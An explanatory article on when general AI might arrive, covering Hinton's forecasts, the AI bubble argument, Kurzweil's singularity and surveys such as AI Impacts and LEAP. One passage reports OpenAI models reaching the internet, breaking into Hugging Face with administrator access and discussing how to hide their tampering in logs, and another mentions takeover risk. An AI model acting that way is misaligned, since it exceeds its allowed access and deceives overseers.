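# When general AI might arrive: forecasts of five to twenty years, a burst AI investment bubble, and the singularity by 2045

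## What the three scenarios claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Computer scientists have guessed when it will arrive since AI research began in the 1950s, and three predictions now dominate public discussion. Geoffrey Hinton, the British-Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, expects AI to overtake human intelligence within about five to twenty years. Some investors and journalists think the boom funding AI is a financial bubble that will burst before that happens. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, predicts a technological singularity, a transformation of human life by machine intelligence, by 2045.

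### Hinton's five to twenty years

For decades Hinton thought human-level AI was far off. In March 2023 he told CBS, in remarks that Fortune (2023) reprinted, that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take "20 years or less". Soon afterwards he left Google to speak freely about the dangers. In a radio report that Connecticut Public (2023) carried in May, he recalled his old estimate as 30 to 50 years and said it was for something with "greater general intelligence than a person". On 3 May he gave the range that has lasted, writing on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence".

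His reasons concerned how efficiently the new models learn. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, while the network under ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion, as Hamilton reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (2023). Yet GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, by Hinton's estimate. He suggested that a network that stores more knowledge in far fewer connections may have a better way of learning than the brain. Copies of a model can also share what they have learned with one another almost instantly, which people cannot do.

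Hinton has since added arguments for why the improvement should continue. He wrote in *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution* (2025) that neural networks work better as they grow and take in more data, and that heavy investment will keep them growing. At a conference in May 2026, he suggested that they may not need much more data, because a model can draw a new conclusion from statements it treats as true and, if that conclusion contradicts another such statement, the contradiction can be used to train it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* that Hinton compared this with AlphaGo, the Go program that began by imitating expert moves and overtook the experts once it generated its own training data.

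These arguments concern the direction of progress and give little indication of its speed. None of them produces the figure of 5 or 20 years. The range is a judgment, and Hinton treats it as one. In a conversation with Senator Bernie Sanders that Fortune covered, he compared forecasting AI to driving in fog. He said the next year or two is clear, but ten years out "we have no idea what's going to happen".

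He has still kept repeating the range. "A reasonable bet is sometime between five and 20 years," he said of AGI in August 2025, according to CNN Business's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025). After a conference in Las Vegas that month, Fox Business's *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans* reported that he thought it was possibly just a few years away. In May 2026 he estimated that AI would take a decade to surpass the world's best mathematicians and perhaps 20 years to reach Einstein's level.

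By November Hinton sounded more alarmed. Sanganee (2026), in *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* for the Danish newspaper *B.T.*, reports him saying that he had been telling people AI might become smarter than them within 10 years. He then heard Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, say it might happen within 18 months, and found that frightening. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports from the lectures the two men gave in Toronto that Hinton now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed. Christiano warned there of a different event, a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

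### The bubble warning

In a bubble, buyers push asset prices well above what the assets' future earnings can justify because they expect prices to keep rising. The argument that AI is in a bubble starts with the fact that AI companies spend first and hope to earn later. Until revenue catches up, investors and lenders have to cover much of their capital expenditure, which is spending on lasting assets such as chips and data centres. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an extreme example. It had just sold shares to the public in November 2026 when Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, pointed out that it had yet to make a net profit and had committed to $1 trillion of infrastructure spending. She compared the buyers' mood to the dotcom boom of the late 1990s and the appetite for subprime mortgage debt before 2008, both of which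 ended in crashes.

The investor Paul Kedrosky told Kennedy that the share sale felt like "the last plane out of Saigon". He said people were buying partly out of fear that AI might soon take their jobs, or do something worse, and they wanted to make money from it first. If these buyers came to think that AGI was thirty years off, they would lose much of their reason to pay today's prices, even if the technology kept improving.

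The strongest form of the warning is that prices will fall far enough to cut off funding before AGI arrives. Kennedy's version is more cautious (a crash "could be happening now") and has no date, which makes it hard to refute. A correction, which is a fall of more than 10% from a recent high in a share index, would not be enough to confirm the warning. AI shares fell in autumn 2026, but fairly priced shares can fall that much too.

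### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil predicts that AI will reach human intelligence by 2029, and that by 2045 people will merge with machines and intelligence will expand a millionfold. He gave these dates in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and repeated them in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He bases them on extending exponential trends in computing. The dates are fixed, unlike a forecast of "five to twenty years", which moves later each time someone repeats it. The 2029 prediction can be checked in about three years.

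Kurzweil calls this merger the Singularity. The word also refers more broadly to a hypothesised period in which technology, driven by machine intelligence, changes too fast for people to follow or control. The usual mechanism is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each round goes faster than the last. In September 2026, Hinton, his fellow neural-network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could trigger such an explosion, as Stan reported in *The window for action may close* (2026).

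### Which machine, exactly?

Forecasters who seem to disagree about dates often mean different things by AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most paid work, across many fields, at least as well as people can. This is close to the definition at the start of this section, though paid work can also include manual jobs.

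High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a much stricter standard, requiring that unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The term comes from surveys of AI researchers run by the group AI Impacts. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

Suppose a company builds a system that works entirely through a screen. It drafts contracts, keeps accounts, writes software and reads medical scans as well as a good professional does. This system is an AGI because it does most intellectual work at least as well as people. It is not HLMI, both because it cannot fit a boiler and because for some office jobs it costs more to run than a person's salary. It is not a superintelligence either, because it matches good professionals but does not far exceed the best ones.

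The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In one survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the typical date for full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could take over every occupation completely, was 69 years later than the typical date for HLMI. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so most of that gap must come from how people respond to the question. Even with the same definition, rewording the question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

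Hinton's statements show the same drift. In 2023 he estimated when "general purpose" AI would arrive, and then when something more intelligent than a person would, both of which are close to AGI. In a December 2025 essay, he wrote that most experts believe AI will become "much smarter than humans at almost everything" within 20 years, which is close to superintelligence. If readers compare his numbers without the thresholds, he will seem to have changed his mind when he may not have.

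None of the three scenarios requires AI to be conscious. Lichtenberg describes a 2026 exchange in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Hinton that language models are "interactive fiction" and that nobody is creating new beings. Marcus may well be right, but a system with no inner life could still do most intellectual work.

AI systems in December 2026 are very strong at some of that work but still need people for the rest. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an October interview, reports that Hinton gave a GPT model a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm. Within minutes it had designed the experiment, run the code and returned results, which used to take a week. Hinton still chose the problem, judged which direction to pursue and decided what the results meant. The same article describes AI as strongest on digital tasks with clear inputs and outputs, such as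 junior programming and data analysis, and says people are still needed for work that depends on judgment in a field, responsibility and personal contact. Models can also act on their own in ways nobody wanted. In a case that Christiano cites and Sanganee retells, OpenAI models got onto the internet, broke into the online community Hugging Face with administrator-level access and discussed how to hide their tampering with the logs. Kennedy writes that superintelligence is not here yet, though Hinton believes that AI is close to developing its own successors without human help.

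### Reading a forecast, and where 2045 falls

A forecast of this kind is most informative as a probability distribution, which divides 100% of the forecaster's belief among the possible dates and "never". The forecaster in this table is invented.

| When AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 15% | 15% |
| 2031–2035 | 25% | 40% |
| 2036–2040 | 15% | 55% |
| 2041–2060 | 25% | 80% |
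| After 2060, or never | 20% | 100% |

The median forecast is the year in which the cumulative probability of the event passes 50%. If the 15% probability for 2036–2040 is spread evenly, at 3% a year, the total reaches 49% at the end of 2038 and 52% at the end of 2039, so the median is 2039. The most likely five-year period is earlier, 2031–2035.

A second forecaster who put 20% on each year from 2037 to 2041 would also have a median of 2039, but would see no chance that AGI arrives by 2030 or that it never arrives. For a group, the median is the middle answer. If five people say 2030, 2033, 2039, 2060 and 2100, the median is 2039, and it would still be 2039 if the last person said 2300.

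Hinton did not say how likely he thought his range of "five to twenty years" was to be right, so it gives neither a median nor a distribution. In his 2024 Romanes Lecture, he gave AI a probability of 0.5 of getting smarter than people within 20 years, as Analytics India Magazine reported, which puts his median in 2044. That is later than most readers would infer from the range, because they would probably assume that twenty years is near the outer limit, whereas in the lecture half of the probability lay beyond it.

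The dates this range covers also depend on when the count starts. From 2023, five to twenty years means 2028 to 2043. Hinton gave the same range in August 2025, when it meant 2030 to 2045. Counted from December 2026, it means 2031 to 2046. If the dates had stayed fixed since 2023, the forecast would now be about two to seventeen years.

Hinton's range includes 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, when counted from today, though it did not when counted from 2023. This doesn't mean Hinton has adopted Kurzweil's date, because his range is for when AI will overtake people. Kurzweil's comparable date is 2029, which is inside the range counted from 2023 but outside it counted from today. Hinton's latest estimate, perhaps within 10 years, points to 2036 or earlier.

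### How the claims fit together

The three predictions concern a capability, a market and a runaway process, and all of them could come true. AI shares might crash in 2028, AGI might arrive in 2035 and a singularity might follow in 2045. Internet use kept growing after dotcom shares collapsed in 2000. A crash could still delay AGI, because training larger models takes investors' money. The predictions conflict only over the order of events, since the bubble is supposed to burst first. If AI overtook people within Christiano's 18 months, the bubble would have to burst by about the middle of 2028.

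AGI might not protect shareholders from losses either. Several companies might reach it at about the same time and compete until the price of a machine's work fell close to the cost of running the machine. Customers would then get most of the benefit, and the investors who paid for the data centres might never get their money back.

AGI and the singularity are more closely linked. A singularity in the broad sense needs machine intelligence to drive it, presumably at the level of AGI or above, so a singularity by 2045 cannot be more probable than AGI by 2045. But AGI could arrive without a singularity. Machines as good as human researchers might still have to wait for experiments, chips and power stations, and each improvement might be harder than the last. Kurzweil himself expects human-level AI sixteen years before a singularity in 2045. Someone who thinks AGI has a 70% chance of arriving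 by 2045, and that a singularity would also have come by then in 30% of those cases, should put the chance of a singularity by 2045 at 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%.

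## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys pool the judgments of hundreds or thousands of AI researchers, whereas Hinton's range is his own judgment. One survey produced a widely quoted forecast of an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, a year calculated from the researchers' answers.

### How answers become a date

AI Impacts ran the survey in October 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) identified about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They found email addresses for 20,066, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 of the people they could reach (15%) responded. Respondents received $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. To keep it short, Grace and colleagues gave each person a random selection of the questions, so the HLMI date is based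 on 1,714 people's answers and the date for full automation of labour (FAOL) on 774.

The timing questions came in two forms, and each respondent received one at random and kept it for the whole survey. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years form, they estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (for other milestones, the last date was 50 years away). Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. Grace and colleagues threw out impossible sets, such as those in which the probability of having reached a milestone fell over time.

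Three points leave gaps, so Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, showing the probability that the milestone has arrived by any given year. They used the gamma distribution, in which the chance of arrival around t years from now is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ). The number k sets the curve's shape, such as whether the chance is high from the start or stays near zero for years and then climbs, and θ stretches or squeezes the curve in time. With only two numbers to adjust, the curve usually passes close to the three points but not exactly through them. It also has to reach 100% eventually, so it cannot properly represent someone who thinks HLMI may be impossible. Where a respondent wrote "never", Grace and colleagues entered 100 million years.

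Finally, for each year, they averaged everyone's probability that HLMI would exist by then. The averaged curve crosses 50% about 24 years after 2023, which gives 2047.

This figure is the point where the average of the respondents' probability curves crosses 50%. It is often called the survey's median, though it is not the middle respondent's answer. Suppose three people expect even odds of HLMI in 10, 20 and 100 years, and each has the simplest gamma curve (k = 1), for which the probability after t years is 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the number of years until that person's even-odds date. The middle answer is 20 years and the average answer is 43, while the averaged curve crosses 50% after about 23 years. Averaging the curves therefore limits the influence of people with very distant dates without ignoring them.

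### An earlier poll

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the best-known poll before this series, published in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013, they questioned four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040.

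The mix of groups affected that date. The AGI conference-goers gave a median of 2040, while the other three groups gave 2048, 2050 and 2050. The AGI group also had a 65% response rate, against 10% for the Greek association, so people with a particular interest in building AGI supplied 72 of the 170 responses. The mean was much later, 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers can raise a mean substantially. Seven people said the probability would never reach 50%, and Müller and Bostrom left them out of both figures.

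Müller and Bostrom also used the term "HLMI", but for a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is close to AGI as defined here. This is easier to achieve than the AI Impacts version, because the machine did not have to do every task or cost less than a worker. The first AI Impacts survey, a few years later, asked a harder question, so its date of 2061 does not necessarily mean that researchers had become more pessimistic.

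Participants were far more sceptical in a still earlier vote, held at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research. They voted on the earliest date by which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never", according to unpublished results that Müller and Bostrom obtained.

### Three rounds of the same questions

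AI Impacts asked nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so its surveys are more useful for tracking opinion than a comparison between unrelated polls. The table gives the year in which the averaged forecast curve reaches each probability.

| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
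| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

(For the 2016 FAOL date, Grace and colleagues give 2138 in one place and 2136 in another.)

The date by which AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving moved by one year in the six years to 2022, then by thirteen years in the next fourteen months. OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4 during those fourteen months, which probably contributed to the change.

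The drop probably did not come from asking different people, although the 2023 survey covered six publication venues and the 2022 one only two. Within the 2023 sample, researchers from the two original conferences gave almost the same HLMI date as the rest. A change in wording cannot explain the drop either, because among people who received the fixed-probabilities form in both years, the typical answer fell by about 12 years (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 17).

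However, forecasts hardly moved for the 32 narrower tasks included in both rounds, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. The dates by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of doing each task came forward by only one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. ChatGPT may have shown researchers something about the generality of AI that no single task captures. Or the publicity may have changed their broad impression of progress more than their detailed expectations. The survey cannot separate these explanations, but the second would be a reason to trust the thirteen-year shift less.

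### Every task or every job

The FAOL dates are much harder to take at face value. Machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Yet respondents to the 2023 survey put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, and the gap was more than 60 years in each earlier round.

The definitions do little to explain the gap. Both set the same standard for the machines, exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and concern "feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but point to two differences in how they presented the questions.

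Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so some people answering about FAOL may have allowed for wars or other disasters. But they would have to think such disruption very likely for it to delay the even-odds date by 69 years, and nothing else in the survey suggests that they do.

The order of the questions seems more important. Before reaching FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Many chose jobs in computing and mathematics or in the sciences, which are the jobs they know best. Someone who has just pictured the hardest parts of their own work is likely to give a later date than someone who has read a general phrase like "every task". Respondents also gave later 50%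 dates for surgeons and AI researchers than for HLMI, so part of the gap appears when people think about one real job, before they are asked about all jobs.

In the January 2024 preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested two further causes, based on their experience of testing the questions. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". They may also take full automation to mean that employers have replaced their workers, despite the instruction about feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make this second misreading when they describe the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

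Thinking about particular jobs may correct a careless first answer by reminding people of work that would be difficult for machines, in which case 2047 is too early. But it may also make people focus on the hardest cases and forget that a general method could solve many problems at once. If so, 2116 is too late.

A third estimate in the survey is much closer to the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area covers a fifth of the distance in five years, the whole distance takes 25 years at that pace. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. Most respondents also thought progress in their area had sped up, which would make 19 years too long. But this is weak support for 2047, because human-level performance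 in separate areas would not necessarily produce a machine that can do everything.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The two forms of the timing question produced very different dates. In 2023, people asked to supply years gave even odds of HLMI by 2040, while people asked to supply probabilities for fixed years gave even odds by 2057. This 17-year gap is wider than the 13-year shift between the last two surveys, and the fixed-years form led to later dates in all three rounds. The published date of 2047 weights the two forms equally, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues write that they do not know which is more accurate.

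A researcher with a settled view would give consistent answers to both kinds of question. One who thinks the chance of HLMI within 10 years is 10% should say "in 10 years" when asked when the chance will reach 10%. But few people have a complete probability curve in mind, and they probably build their answers from whatever the question provides. When asked for the year in which HLMI becomes as likely as not, a respondent may assume that such a year will come fairly soon. When asked for the chance within 10 years, the same respondent may start from zero and feel that 5% or 10% is already a lot. This explanation is a guess, but the size of the effect has been measured.

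The fixed-years form causes a further problem for FAOL. Respondents who received it gave probabilities for dates no later than 2073, 50 years after the survey, but the even-odds date is 2116. For these respondents, the curve after 2073 comes entirely from the gamma formula, and another formula that fitted their answers equally well could have given a very different year. The HLMI date is less affected because it falls within the period the questions covered.

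### Who answers, and can they forecast?

Critics often object that 85% of the people invited did not take part, and that those who did may care unusually strongly about the future of AI. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this self-selection by paying respondents and by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", though recipients could still find out more by following the emails' links to the earlier surveys. Better evidence against the objection is that only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so committed enthusiasts and alarmists cannot have been more than a small part of the sample.

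Grace and colleagues also compared 369 people who responded with 589 who did not. Industry researchers, women, highly cited authors and people in Asia were all less likely to respond. The imbalance for Asia makes the average forecast slightly later, because respondents who took their first degree there expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. About 39% of those who gave a region had studied in Asia. If the true share were 46%, as the lower response rate would imply, correcting for it would bring the average forward by less than a year. This is only a rough check, because it treats people who live in Asia and people who studied there as the same group. A difference of opinion between people who answer surveys and people who ignore them could matter more, and comparing job titles or citation counts would not detect it.

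The objection that AI researchers have no training in forecasting is harder to answer. Grace and colleagues accept it and add that experts in other subjects have often forecast badly. But they reply that researchers know the technology and how it has progressed, and that the average of many poor guesses can still be good.

Averaging many forecasts cancels errors only if people make different mistakes. Suppose each person's forecast has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The error of an average of n forecasts then has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. With 1,714 respondents the second term almost disappears, but the first is the same however many people reply. AI researchers read the same papers and see the same product launches, so they probably share many of their errors. For example, two randomly chosen groups of more than 800 people each gave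 average forecasts 17 years apart because their questions were framed differently. At least one of those averages must be badly wrong, and surveying more people would not have corrected it.

The size of the survey can give a false impression of accuracy. Grace and colleagues publish a narrow confidence band around their averaged HLMI curve, but warn that it is narrow because they surveyed many people, and that those people still disagree widely. The band shows how precisely they measured researchers' average opinion, which could still be wrong.

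In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that some of the survey's questions assume HLMI will be built. This is true of the questions about whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity, which tell respondents to suppose that it exists at some point, but the timing question let people give low probabilities or write "never". The gamma curve reintroduces a similar assumption because it always rises to 100%, though this affects distant dates more than 2047.

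### What later surveys asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society that runs one of the six venues, published a panel report in March 2025 with a survey of its own. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The question did not cover when AGI might arrive, or whether and how soon researchers will find something to add to current approaches, though people sometimes cite the result as evidence that AGI is far away.

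A researcher in the 76% might give scaling alone a 20% chance of ever producing AGI, but see a 60% chance that somebody will supply the missing idea and build it by 2035. That researcher's median forecast would be 2035 or earlier. Another might think AGI will take a century. The result is evidence against forecasts that rely only on building larger versions of the systems of early 2025, but it has little bearing on a forecast like Hinton's, which leaves up to twenty years for new methods.

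The AI Impacts survey is no longer the largest of its kind. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries. The team asked what worried them most about AI, and was interested in their current view of the risks rather than their ability to predict. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This doesn't establish when they expect AGI. They might expect dangerous systems soon, but a researcher who expects AGI in thirty years could also want a slower pace because they think safety research will take that long.

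The latest dates from a large sample of researchers come from the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, which Sarma and colleagues still treated as the most recent in early 2026. Its respondents had seen GPT-4, but they answered before the release of almost all the systems in use today, including the agents that complete long programming tasks on their own. Their even-odds date had just moved by thirteen years in fourteen months, and more than three years have passed since. Newer opinions come from smaller groups, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members regularly answer new questions.

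## Expert panels, superforecasters and prediction platforms

In a one-off survey like the one by AI Impacts, respondents receive the same payment whether or not their forecasts prove accurate. If the next survey gives a different date, it can be hard to tell whether people changed their minds or different people replied. Forecasting panels question the same people again every few weeks or months. Panels and open platforms also state in advance what will decide the answer to each question, so that the organisers can score each forecaster. Some panels recruit superforecasters, who have already proved accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

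### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the LEAP panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes roughly monthly surveys, called waves, of five or six questions each. The first three waves drew 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

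Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with about 16 for the AI Impacts questionnaire. They can also win prizes for accuracy, which the institute awards using proper scoring rules. Under these rules, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. The simplest such rule, the Brier score, penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is p but reports q should expect a penalty of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p) and is smallest when q = p. A forecaster who is 70% sure expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

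Prizes like these work for questions that can be answered within a few years. Nobody can win one soon for a forecast about 2050, so the panel's AGI date depends more on its members' willingness to make an effort without an early reward than its forecasts for next year do.

LEAP's results, too, may be skewed by who replies. Only about 7% of the people on the institute's recruitment lists took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, while employees of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. When Murphy and colleagues gave the over-represented groups less weight, their main results hardly changed. The panel also lost members early on, with 23% fewer experts completing the second wave than the first, though the loss before the third was only 4%.

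### An AGI date with a condition attached

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for AGI dates in Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it could cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. This standard is demanding, but it is easier to meet than HLMI in two respects, since the system needs no physical skills and can cost more than a worker.

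The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 midpoint assumes that AGI arrives this century, a condition that headlines can easily omit. The panel's typical member gives a 20% chance that it won't, so multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives a rough overall probability.

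| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. It is about one in three by 2046, the end of Hinton's range counted from today.

These products are approximate because the 80% and the 25% are separate medians, and the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three panellists give AGI a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 40%, 10% and 25% chance of arriving by 2039. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the panellists' overall chances of AGI by 2039 are 38%, 8% and 12.5%, so the median is 12.5%. Multiplying the medians would have given the exact answer if the panellists who were surest of AGI had also expected it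 soonest.

The range from 2039 to 2065 describes how unsure a typical panellist is, but not how far panellists disagree with one another. Across LEAP's early questions, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation. When experts forecast the share of American work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, the typical expert's middle range was 9% to 28%, while the range for all the experts' forecasts combined was 7% to 35%. The combined range for AGI is probably also wider than the typical panellist's 26 years.

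Even so, the panel is more cautious than the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. Those researchers gave even odds of HLMI by 2047, about ten years before LEAP's overall midpoint, although HLMI is in most respects harder to build and they had seen much weaker AI. The presence of economists and policy specialists on the panel does not obviously explain the difference, because Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between types of expert in the early waves. The form of the question does not explain it either, because LEAP's panellists gave years for fixed probabilities, and that form produced the earlier dates in the AI Impacts survey. The requirement that a majority of panellists agree that AGI exists may make LEAP's dates somewhat later, since experts could argue for years about a system that already meets the definition.

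The panel has produced only one set of AGI dates, so it cannot yet show a trend in them. It has repeated a broader question about AI's impact by 2040, which panellists answered on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both Wave 1 and Wave 8, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because both averages cover the same people, a change in who replied cannot explain the rise. Waves 9 and 10, which ran until early July, covered AI's risks and benefits and produced no newer AGI date.

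### Slow, moderate or rapid

In Wave 1, an earlier LEAP question described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress) and asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each as the best match. The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. Murphy and colleagues first presented these figures as the chances of each scenario, although the question had asked for shares of panellists.

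Critics objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can plan and book a family holiday as well as a good travel agent. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Someone who expected AI to stall in 2025 had no scenario that matched their view. By making this the slowest option, the institute may also have led people to treat that much progress as the minimum.

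One of the paper's authors replied that "best match" covers outcomes slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one, and that a short survey cannot describe every possibility. Some people had told the institute that the slow scenario had already happened. Events have since supported that view for software. By May 2026 an Anthropic model could complete programming tasks that take people about three hours with 80% reliability, so it could probably complete eight-hour tasks with 50% reliability, or was close to doing so. The criticism remains fair for robots, because in late 2025 Metaculus forecasters did not expect comparable household robots until mid-2032, well after the slow scenario's deadline.

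The second objection was that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panellist is certain that 30% of colleagues will choose "rapid", and another sees a 30% chance that all of them will and a 70% chance that none will. Both can answer 30%, but the first thinks "rapid" has no chance of winning a majority, while the second gives it a 30% chance.

The gap between the two readings can be large. Let p be the chance that progress is rapid, a the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share who would choose "rapid" if it is not. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is then pa + (1 − p)b. If the panel would vote unanimously for the right scenario (a = 1, b = 0), a predicted share of 23% means a probability of 23%. If 80% would choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and 20% would choose it when progress is not (a = 0.8, b = 0.2), the same 23% means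 a probability of only 5%.

The author defended the format because it lets the institute score a judgment that no outside statistic can settle, and so pay for it. But the institute accepted the correction after the blogger titotal also pressed the point. It reworded the paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. A vote also settles the AGI question, but that question avoids the error because panellists gave the probability that a majority would agree.

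The Forecasting Research Institute still uses the scenarios as conditions for other forecasts. In Wave 9, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For Wave 10, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, also from the institute, gives an American life expectancy in 2100 of 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress. Forecasters gave these figures directly, so the vote-share problem does not affect them. But "slow" still means quite capable AI, so the comparisons are of little use for judging what would happen if progress stopped.

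### The tournament before LEAP

LEAP's forerunner was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term dangers and tried to persuade one another. For questions too far in the future to settle, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting another group's forecasts. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but if everyone shares a mistake, it rewards them for predicting that mistake.

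In one question, superforecasters and experts predicted when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to expose it as a machine, and show high competence in several other areas. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The 90% ranges were wide, from 2035 to 2120 for superforecasters and 2029 to 2097 for experts. Only about two dozen experts answered.

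In the 2022 tournament, which ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. In Wave 8 of LEAP, they expected AGI three years earlier than experts did. The definitions and many of the participants differ, so the results do not measure the shift precisely, but the superforecasters' earlier scepticism about dates has clearly gone.

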